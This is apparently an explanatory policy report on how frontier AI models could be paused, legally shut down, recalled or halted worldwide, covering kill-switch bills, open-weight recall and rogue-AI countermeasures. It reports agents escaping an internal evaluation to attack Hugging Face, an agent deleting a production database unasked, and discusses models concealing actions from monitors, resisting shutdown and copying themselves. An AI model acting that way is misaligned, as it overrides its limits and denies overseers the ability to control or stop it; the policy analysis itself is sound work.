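In these pauses, OpenAI delayed work on its next models, which had no customers yet, so nobody outside the company needed a replacement. In the June shutdown, by contrast, Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from its customers but could keep developing new models.

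A company that pauses training still loses time to its competitors. On METR's latest trend, the length of task that frontier models can complete doubles every 110 days. It therefore grows by about 9% in two weeks:

2^(14/110) ≈ 1.09

It grows by about 30% in six weeks, the length of the delay that Anthropic announced in November. These figures probably overstate how much progress a developer loses during a pause, because its researchers can keep planning experiments and improving methods while a training run is on hold.

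## Who can legally order a frontier model shut down?

As of early December 2026, the United States has no law written for shutting down a dangerous AI model, so in June the government used export controls instead. Since August, the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market. Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers, but Congress hasn't passed any, and the British government has rejected one such proposal.

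### Powers that already exist

Export controls usually restrict the transfer of goods, software and technical information to foreigners. Someone who uses a hosted model receives only its answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers, so it's debatable whether the company has exported anything. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the June order, and that a legal technology firm, Legion LegalTech, sued. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of the month but "reserves the right to reevaluate", so it still claims the power to impose them.

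Even if the courts accept that claim, export controls are an unreliable way to shut down a model. Anthropic lacked working nationality checks in June, but a company that had them could obey the same order and keep serving Americans. British law has a similar gap. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that the Export Control Act 2002 could apply to AI but wouldn't directly stop a British company from using British technology.

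President Trump had also signed an executive order on AI in early June. It asked developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The review may give officials an earlier warning, but it is voluntary and doesn't let them block a release.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a purpose-built shutdown power. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to require the provider of a general-purpose model to correct a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the power covers only the EU market, so a company could comply by blocking EU users while running the same model for everyone else.

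European authorities have a separate power to order the withdrawal of "high-risk" AI, meaning AI for sensitive uses such as hiring. Mondaq's lawyers aren't sure how this power would work when a system runs outside the EU but causes harm inside it. The Commission would presumably face the same difficulty with American models.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. A draft dated ten days earlier, posted by Lieu's office, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency.

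The draft covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Its rules apply to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue.

Heron would easily pass the first test. Its training took 100,000 chips for 100 days, or 240 million chip-hours, which would cost $480 million at an assumed $2 an hour. At the same price and efficiency, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the amount used to train GPT-4. The threshold in FLOP would rise as computing became cheaper. If performance per dollar kept improving 1.49× a year, $100 million would buy about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP three years later.

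The revenue test may be a bigger problem because a new model earned nothing the year before. If officials applied the test to each model separately, Fable 5 would have been exempt in June. The Secretary could correct this, since the draft requires the department to update its definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

A covered company would need the technical ability to:

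- stop inference
- end all users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down.

The draft doesn't explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference. None of the four abilities involves stopping a training run, so the bill mainly provides for shutting down finished models rather than halting development.

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

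- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from monitoring or shutdown software
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

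The last category has no minimum level of harm. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a software company's production database in April and then wrote that it should have asked first. If the agent used a covered model, the deletion might count as a loss of control even if the damage was far below $100 million. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, but the definition leaves a lot to the Secretary's judgement.

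Before acting, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then have to carry out the order "as soon as practicable", preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. The department would check compliance through audits, system data or inspections. Keeping the weights would let investigators study the model and let the company restart it if the government later agreed.

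A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary who issued the order to reconsider it, but the order would stay in force. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and failing to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The draft sets no deadline for the court's ruling and no expiry date for the order.

A developer that defies an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or about $109 million a day, so the maximum fine would add about 18% to that spending. A large developer could afford to pay it for weeks. But the Attorney General could also sue, and a developer would find it harder to treat a court order as a business expense.

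The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. Otherwise he'll have to reintroduce it, though he'll then be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House his party controls. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on which AI proposals could become law.

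### Three cases the bill could miss

The draft fits a company that sells a large model from its own servers. It fits three other cases less well.

| Case | Would the draft cover it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent attacks outsiders during a company's internal test | Doubtful | Incidents during "structured testing" don't count |
| A developer keeps a model for its own use | Not if it sells no other covered model; otherwise unclear | A covered company must offer its technology to others |
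| Someone else runs an open-weight model | Usually not | Most people and companies running copies won't meet the sales and revenue tests |

The first case resembles the Hugging Face attack, which began during an internal OpenAI evaluation. The draft requires all four kinds of incident to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses, and the draft defines it as taking place in a controlled environment. The government could therefore argue that the red-teaming ended when OpenAI's agents escaped. OpenAI could reply that the attack was still part of "other structured testing", a phrase the draft doesn't define.

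Officials would find this gap hard to close on their own. The draft would let the Secretary revise the definitions of a covered company and a covered system, but it gives no similar power over the definition of an incident. Congress would need to change that definition for the bill to cover the kind of event that preceded it.

The attack also involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Broadband Breakfast describes the bill as covering systems offered to third parties, which would exclude that model. But the bill could also be read to include it. OpenAI would probably count as a covered company because of its existing products, and the duty to maintain an off switch applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which might include an expensive internal model. A developer that sold nothing and used its models only for its own research would clearly be exempt, however capable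 those models became.

For open-weight models, whether the draft rules apply depends on who runs the copy. A hosting company that earned $500 million from selling access to one would be covered. A smaller host would not, nor would a company that used the model only for its own work. The draft also exempts anyone who operates or offers a system solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

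The original developer of a model with published weights might still be a covered company, but it couldn't stop other people from running copies on their own computers. If officials read the duty to maintain an off switch as applying to every copy, a covered company couldn't legally publish weights. That reading would also cause problems for private installations, since Anthropic told a court that it had no kill switch for the models it supplied to the Pentagon. Under the draft, the Secretary must consider how companies make weights available when updating the definitions, but the question remains open.

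### Other proposals

Other politicians have chosen different people to hold the power and different events to trigger it.

| Proposal | Who would decide | Trigger | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, US House | Secretary of Commerce | A company's actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced, not passed |
| AI Emergency Button Act, US Senate | The developer | The developer's judgement | Blocked in September |
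| Senate Bill 1047, California | The developer | Conditions in the developer's own safety plan | Vetoed in 2024 |
| New clause 12, UK House of Commons | Secretary of State | A cyber emergency that involves AI and poses a catastrophic risk | Opposed by the government |
| Sanders–Casar bill, US Congress | Congress, in advance | Training above 10^25 operations, or superintelligence | Proposed, not passed |

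The FRONTIER Act would give the government more power over AI companies than Lieu's bill would. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development, and companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. Such an order could apply to an unreleased model, and officials wouldn't have to wait for harm to occur. The Act would also create an official to license independent organisations that assess AI companies, which could give the government better evidence than a company's own account.

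Its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, hoped for faster progress. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte wanted a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December. A dispute over state laws stands in the way. The bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. Lieu wants a federal minimum that lets states go further, and in November Trahan outlined a version that would do this.

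Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block, and Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul feared an open-ended rule could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy thought another study would cause delay.

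Paul's example is a good argument for narrow definitions. Lieu's thresholds would exclude nearly all hospitals and small software firms, but might include a large company that builds its products on someone else's frontier model.

California's legislature tried a similar approach two years earlier. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Unlike Lieu's draft, it explicitly included stopping a training run. But it covered only copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law based on size could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous.

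California's governor issued an executive order on AI in September 2026. Such orders mainly direct state agencies and can't give the state powers over private companies that the legislature hasn't granted, so the order can't replace the bill that Newsom vetoed.

In Britain, Sobel (2026) proposed letting a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system it runs, in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Data-centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, set up secure communications with the government and hold regular drills. Because officials and operators would have practised together, this could solve the practical problem of carrying out a shutdown, which the American proposals mostly leave to developers.

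The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a security or operational failure in an important computer network, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, argued that the power would also help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. This is doubtful because the proposal covers only AI systems already available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so a secret model still in training wouldn't qualify.

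A power to close a British data centre could stop an attack running from that building, even if it couldn't stop the same model elsewhere. The government's objection that banning models in Britain wouldn't stop development abroad therefore doesn't really answer the amendment, though it is stronger for foreign models that British users reach over the internet. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports a different complaint, that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. A British switch wouldn't have helped customers who lost access to Fable 5 because of a decision in Washington.

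LBC reports that officials were still considering other targeted measures when they rejected the kill switch. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled its own amendment on 19 October to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. The amendment may help the government notice a dangerous system, but it doesn't provide a way to turn one off.

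A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, permanently banning superintelligence and pausing training above 10^25 operations. That threshold is about half the compute used to train GPT-4 and one thirty-fifth of that used for Heron, so the pause would cover essentially every new frontier model trained in the United States. The bill would leave existing models running.

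A compute cap is easier to apply than the bill's definition of superintelligence, which includes systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Current models already do this on some tasks and fail badly on others, so officials would have to decide which tasks counted. But a fixed cap weakens as algorithms improve. If algorithms become 3× more efficient each year, a model trained just under the limit three years from now could perform like one trained today with 2.7 × 10^26 operations.

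### Who should hold the power?

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers haven't made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off, or when its use would be justified, and the proposals support their criticism.

Kennedy would leave the decision to companies. They know their systems best and can act fastest, but they lose revenue by shutting a model down and may not want to admit that it's dangerous. Lieu would let the government overrule them. That would address this conflict of interest, but an official could use the power to punish a company for political reasons. Anthropic was in a public dispute with the administration before the June order. Nothing establishes that the dispute caused the order, but a company in such a dispute would have good reason to want an independent check. Mondaq reports that American technology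 companies want a law with objective, transparent rules that would be less open to political pressure than export controls.

Under Lieu's draft, an order could take effect without approval from anyone outside the executive branch. This is sensible in an emergency, when waiting for a judge could cause harm, but the draft is weak in letting the order continue indefinitely while the company appeals. The British amendment has stronger checks. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, whereas Lieu's draft requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline. The High Court could also cancel requirements imposed under the amendment's enforcement powers or award compensation.

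There is also a dispute about how much evidence officials should need. Lieu complains that in June Washington had to "improvise with a blunt trade instrument", with no defined risk thresholds. Yet his bill probably wouldn't have authorised the June shutdown. Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but that alone isn't one of the four covered incidents. Requiring an incident protects companies from orders based on weak or disputed evidence, which is how Anthropic considered the June order, but officials might have to wait for a disaster even when they had a credible warning. The FRONTIER Act's test of imminent risk would let them act before an incident, but it leaves more room for mistaken orders.

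Either test depends on officials finding out in time. Lieu's draft gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If the rule had applied to the Hugging Face attack, with the 15 days starting when OpenAI realised what its agents had done, the report would have been due on 4 August, more than three weeks after the attack began. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quotes Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates as saying that AI systems don't yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist shutdown. Gates would rather make monitoring mandatory. The Hugging Face attack supports his view on monitoring, but a company also needs a tested way to act on what it finds.

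Lieu proposes using smaller measures first to avoid needless disruption. The government could have a company slow a model down, limit its users or computing power, disable one capability, or move customers to an earlier version. In June, a restriction like the classifier that Anthropic later added might have made the 18-day shutdown unnecessary.

Lieu's draft bill would not oblige the Secretary to try a smaller measure before a shutdown, although he describes it as a commitment to "restrict first". The Secretary would have to *consider* requiring these intermediate measures when writing the rules, and any emergency order would have to be proportionate. Customers who depend on a model would also have little protection. Mondaq quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let the company suspend a service that becomes illegal and exclude liability for the resulting losses.

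Trump objects to binding rules more generally. On 14 September he wrote that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". He prefers the industry to police itself, and later that month he signed a voluntary accord with six technology executives that provides for internal and external auditors. Yet his administration issued the June order, so he evidently accepts that the government may sometimes stop a model. A law such as Lieu's would add to that power but also set conditions on its use.

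Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but before the election Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if they won. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports new majorities of at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

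## Can a model be recalled once copies are out?

Nobody can reliably recall a model once other people have copies of its weights. Governments and companies can still make the copies harder to find and run. This works better against the largest models, which need a rack of expensive chips, than against small ones that run on a gaming PC.

A copy of Heron on someone else's computer never receives its developer's shutdown commands, because the model's weights are only a list of numbers and can be run without contacting anyone. An expiry date wouldn't help much either, since it would be part of the software that runs the model, and anyone with the weights can use other software.

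Holders will respond to a recall differently depending on how they got the weights, though technically it makes no difference whether they downloaded them, got them from a leaker or stole them. A customer with a contract may delete the file when asked. Someone who downloaded it under an open licence usually has a legal right to keep it, and a thief will try to hide it.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, concludes that once copies of a model's weights are out, its developer's power to monitor use, ban users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model is "lost permanently". A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily.

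Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that the French company put the model's weights on Hugging Face in October. By Mistral's own figures, Large 4 refuses 96.6% of harmful requests in standard tests. But according to iXBT.com's *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), the company warns that the protections on its own servers don't carry over to copies that other people host.

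### What it takes to run a copy

The memory needed to hold a model is simple to estimate:

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight

Amazon released Ergo's 1.1 trillion weights on 1 December 2026. The download sizes below are from eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*. The last column shows each size divided by the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, rounded up.

| Precision | Bytes per weight | Calculated size | Actual download | H100s to hold it |
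|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 | 2.2 TB | 2.22 TB | 28 |
| 8-bit | 1 | 1.1 TB | 1.17 TB | 15 |
| 4-bit | 0.5 | 550 GB | 626 GB | 8 |

The smaller versions store weights less precisely, which saves memory but can make the answers slightly worse. Their downloads are somewhat bigger than calculated, probably because they include scaling numbers and keep a few sensitive weights at higher precision.

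Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, so the 4-bit version would leave only 14 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. Sixteen chips are more realistic for long tasks. They would draw about 27 kilowatts, including cooling. At $2 per chip-hour, they would cost $32 an hour, or about $280,000 a year.

Ergo is a mixture of experts that uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion weights for each token, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). This cuts the computation per token to about a twentieth but doesn't much reduce the memory needed, because the next token may use a different set of weights.

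A small model needs far less memory. Qwen3.8-27B, a popular open-weight model from Alibaba, has about 27 billion weights, so it takes up 54 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, 27 at 8-bit and 13.5 at 4-bit. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 gigabytes, so the 16-bit version won't fit on one card, the 8-bit version just fits, and the 4-bit version leaves plenty of room for a long conversation. At 4-bit, Ergo would need 20 of these cards.

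A person can run Qwen3.8-27B at home without anyone noticing. But to run Ergo at a useful speed, they must rent or own a kind of server that is unusual in a house, and the authorities could look for those servers.

### How far open weights trail the frontier

A recall matters less if other people can soon download an equally capable model. Epoch AI, AISI, Mozilla and Hugging Face have all estimated how long that takes. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gives its estimate in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Hugging Face gives its own in an autumn report, which AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* summarises.

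| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability index | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | METR's time horizons | About 4.4 months |
| Hugging Face | Autumn 2026 | Overall | 2 to 5 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber capabilities only | 6 to 7 months |

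AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it had fewer tests of that kind.

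The gap narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had been for most of 2025. But AISI cautions that open-weight models might not repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI, the US government's testing body, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The October estimate for the newer GLM-5.3 in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* suggests the gap may have widened again, though Epoch and AISI use different tests.

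A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Mozilla assumes that closed models' time horizons double every 5.5 months. At that rate, closed models can do tasks 1.7 times as long as models 4.4 months behind them can. With METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the tasks would be 2.3 times as long.

By these estimates, even a successful recall would only delay public access to a model's abilities. If a thief published Heron and the authorities somehow destroyed every copy, people could probably download a similarly capable model within about half a year. The delay would still be useful, because defenders could spend it fixing the weaknesses that Heron could find.

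Models that run on consumer hardware are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index, one point more than OpenAI's o1 had scored less than eight months earlier. Epoch warned that developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

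If this lag still held, a gaming card would run a model about as good as GPT-6 Astra between March and September 2027. Ahmad Osman expects slower progress, with a 32-gigabyte card running a model as good as GLM-5.2 in late 2027, a forecast he calls conservative (AI Engineer, 2026). GLM-5.2 matched the February 2026 frontier on AISI's short cyber tasks, so his forecast implies a lag of almost two years on such tasks. Both forecasts are about new, more efficient models, since nobody expects GLM-5.2 itself to fit on the card.

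### Attempts to withdraw a model

Removing the file from public websites is the obvious first step, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies, and any of them could upload it somewhere else. Removal from Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million public models, would still make the model harder for casual users to find.

Meta and Microsoft have both tried to withdraw model weights. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but they kept circulating.

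In April 2024, a Microsoft team published a model called WizardLM-2 and soon withdrew it, saying they had missed a required test for toxic output. Users had already downloaded the weights, and some posted copies on Hugging Face, so the model remained available.

Both withdrawals failed, although neither company tried very hard. No government ordered people to delete their copies, and Microsoft had published WizardLM-2 under a licence that let people pass it on. Serious criminal penalties would probably persuade many more people to delete a dangerous model. But the recall would still fail if even one person kept a copy and shared it later.

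### Hosts, clouds and replacement

Governments could also ban companies from selling access to a model, which would affect the many customers who don't want to manage their own servers. Developers can restrict some of these sales by contract. ABC Money reports that Ergo's licence restricts resale by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue. Such a term won't deter criminals, though it might discourage a large hosting company.

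According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. By December, it was considering restricting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Amazon's Peter DeSantis said customers worried that new rules might block these models or force companies to disclose that they used them.

Such restrictions would mostly affect businesses that obey American law. Chinese companies dominate open-weight AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026), so the US government would have little direct power over the developers or their users abroad.

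Cloud companies could do more, at least against very large models. Most people who want to run a model like Ergo have to rent the chips, and a cloud company can close their accounts. But it would first have to find out which customers were running the model, and it may not routinely inspect what they do on rented machines.

Even if the five largest owners of AI chips cooperated fully, plenty of hardware would remain outside their control. At the end of 2025, everyone else had about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, enough to hold roughly 290,000 copies of Ergo at 16 chips each. Much of that hardware is busy with other work, but running a single copy takes only a tiny part of it.

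Ordinary users would gradually switch from the old model to newer ones that give better or cheaper answers. An attacker's copy would remain as capable as before, but it would become less dangerous if defenders used newer models to repair the flaws it can exploit.

People disagree about whether defenders can keep up. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to respond to the July attack. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* considers this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Epoch AI's work supports the critic on one point. It reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update.

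### A model that copies itself

A model that could copy itself to new computers would be even harder to recall, because deleting one copy wouldn't stop the others from making more. AISI has tested the separate abilities this would require, such as obtaining computing power and keeping a copy running. The best models' success rate on these tasks rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. But AISI judged in 2025 that a model would be unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions.

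Success on the parts doesn't imply equal success on the whole. If an attempt required four independent steps and a model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four only 13% of the time:

0.6^4 ≈ 0.13

Real targets also have defenders, and a failed attempt may alert them. But a model that can try again has better odds than this calculation suggests. AISI's judgement is also becoming outdated, since frontier models' time horizons grew roughly tenfold between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

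The most capable models are so large that they would be hard to copy and run elsewhere. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, the smallest version of Ergo would take about 14 hours to copy. The copy would then need at least eight H100s, and their owner would have a good chance of noticing that expensive chips were busy with unknown work. A model small enough for a gaming card could run on far more machines, but today it would also be less capable, and so less likely to copy itself onto them. Size will offer less protection as small models improve.

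To contain such a model, people would have to remove copies faster than it makes them. Suppose there are 100 copies and each makes another every ten days on average, so the number grows 10% a day. If defenders find and delete 5% a day, the number still doubles every two weeks. If they delete 15% a day, it halves every two weeks. Getting from 100 copies to one would still take about three months, and the number could grow again from that one copy.

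### Nuclear pulses, an internet shutdown and hunter programs

RAND's Michael Vermeer, who calls a global cutoff almost impossible, told Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* that people discussing worst-case scenarios "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities." Vermeer (2025) therefore examined three of these options in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, choosing ones that the United States might be able to carry out alone and quickly. He assumed that an AI outside human control had spread around the world, or soon would, and posed an imminent catastrophic threat.

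The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that causes sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would create 500 volts in a one-centimetre piece of metal, which could destroy small electronic parts. A slower part of the pulse can also damage the power grid.

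A windowless building with metal walls would reduce the field about tenfold, and large data centres may be among the better-shielded targets. The strongest fields also cover only about 100,000 square kilometres per explosion, roughly the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out in time, because the atmosphere has to recover between pulses.

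The attack could cripple electricity and communications over huge areas. Other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer's main technical uncertainty is how much equipment would fail, which nobody can know without setting off a weapon. If the AI had backups or shielded machines, the attack might hurt people's ability to respond more than it hurt the AI.

The purpose of shutting down the internet would be to stop copies from spreading and working together. The internet consists of about 200,000 networks that exchange information about where to send data. If the largest networks all withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of those networks belong to companies outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes.

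The American government would find it easier to disrupt the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run the 13 main servers at its root. Other computers keep local copies, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. The AI could also avoid the problem by using numerical addresses directly.

Physically disconnecting the internet would take even more cooperation. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Some traffic would continue over satellites and private cables.

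All of these methods would harm banks, emergency services, factories and anyone else who depends on the internet. They would leave every copy of the AI intact, and people would have to find and delete those copies without using the internet to coordinate. This weakens Thinh Nguyen's claim that a complete internet shutdown would guarantee a stop, because someone running Qwen3.8-27B at home would hardly be affected.

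Vermeer considers specialised AI the more promising option, though still highly speculative. One kind of program, which he calls "digital vermin", would spread across computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Another, the "hunter/killer", would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Either would have to break into computers as effectively as the rogue AI did. The defenders would have the advantage of being able to use whole data centres openly, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power.

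The main uncertainty is whether people could control a program strong enough to defeat a rogue AI. Strict limits might make a hunter too weak to succeed, but loosening them could leave the world with a second AI out of control. A built-in off switch would help people remove the vermin afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first. Even a program that worked perfectly could damage or slow computers that people need.

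These options can also interfere with one another. Vermeer suggests using specialised AI first, then an internet shutdown, and nuclear pulses only as a last resort. Hunter programs need a network to reach their targets, so shutting down the internet too early could cut them off.

Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre. He says these would probably be better whenever the authorities can identify specific targets. A model the size of Ergo would have such targets, because each copy needs a server full of AI chips. But the copies could be in dozens of countries. Vermeer therefore recommends that governments plan together before a crisis, so that each could act quickly against the copies on its territory.

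## What would it take to halt frontier AI worldwide?

To halt frontier AI worldwide, the United States and China would have to agree to track AI chips, open their data centres to inspectors and limit the compute that anyone may use for training. They could begin most of this with existing technology, though nobody has built chips that can reliably enforce such limits by themselves. Neither government has agreed to any limit. A fixed cap would become less effective as algorithms improved. At recent rates of progress, developers who obeyed a cap of 10^25 operations could match today's best models within about one to four years.

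Most of the detailed plans come from MIRI, the non-profit behind the highest estimates of algorithmic progress. It wants a halt because it expects superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. MIRI therefore has a motive to make a halt look feasible, but its researchers are fairly frank about the gaps in their plans.

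*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures and grades how ready the technology for each one is. Fifteen get a high grade, meaning that no technical obstacle remains. Twelve get a medium grade because they would take significant effort to put into practice, and eight get a low grade because they lack even working prototypes. The table groups some of the main measures.

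| Component | Technology exists now | Still to build |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production | Spotting new chip factories; confirming that a factory has shut down | Tighter control of equipment and materials; inspections inside factories; checks that new chips contain the required controls |
| Chip location | Tracking shipments from makers and distributors | Registered sites to hold most chips; chips that securely report where they are |
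| Data-centre inspection | Periodic visits; permanent monitoring | Rules for deciding which sites need monitoring |
| Limits on training and inference | Compute thresholds; controls fitted to a whole data centre | Chips that can only run models; limits built into chips; monitoring of home computers |
| Detecting violations | Spying, whistleblowers, tracking key researchers | A workable definition of banned research; AI auditors |

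These grades cover only the technology. For example, Barnett and colleagues rate the tracking of researchers as ready because police and intelligence agencies already know how to follow people, but a government might not agree to do it.

### The firms that make AI chips

Developers need chips, data, algorithms and skilled people. Chips are the easiest of these to control because they are physical objects that only a few factories can make. Anyone can copy text or code in seconds, and a researcher can carry an idea across a border.

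*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) traces the supply chain for AI chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors inside them, and in 2025 it made most of these processors with a process that probably only two or three factories supported. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Two or three firms dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, where SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the leaders.

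An ASML machine is hard to copy or hide. It is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The supplement estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to reproduce the whole supply chain.

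Nvidia may be the easiest of these firms to do without. Google designs its own chips, and shipments of them have grown quickly in 2026, but Google relies on TSMC, as Nvidia does. A government could therefore restrict both companies' chips by controlling TSMC or ASML, but not by controlling Nvidia alone.

These companies are in the United States and in places that depend on it for security, so the US and a few partners could stop most production without China's consent. But China has a growing chip industry, and if only the US and its partners stopped, Huawei would have the market to itself. Taiwan's status is another difficulty, since China claims the island and wouldn't accept it as an equal party to a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement for nuclear material, under which Taiwan accepts international inspections without belonging to the treaty that requires them.

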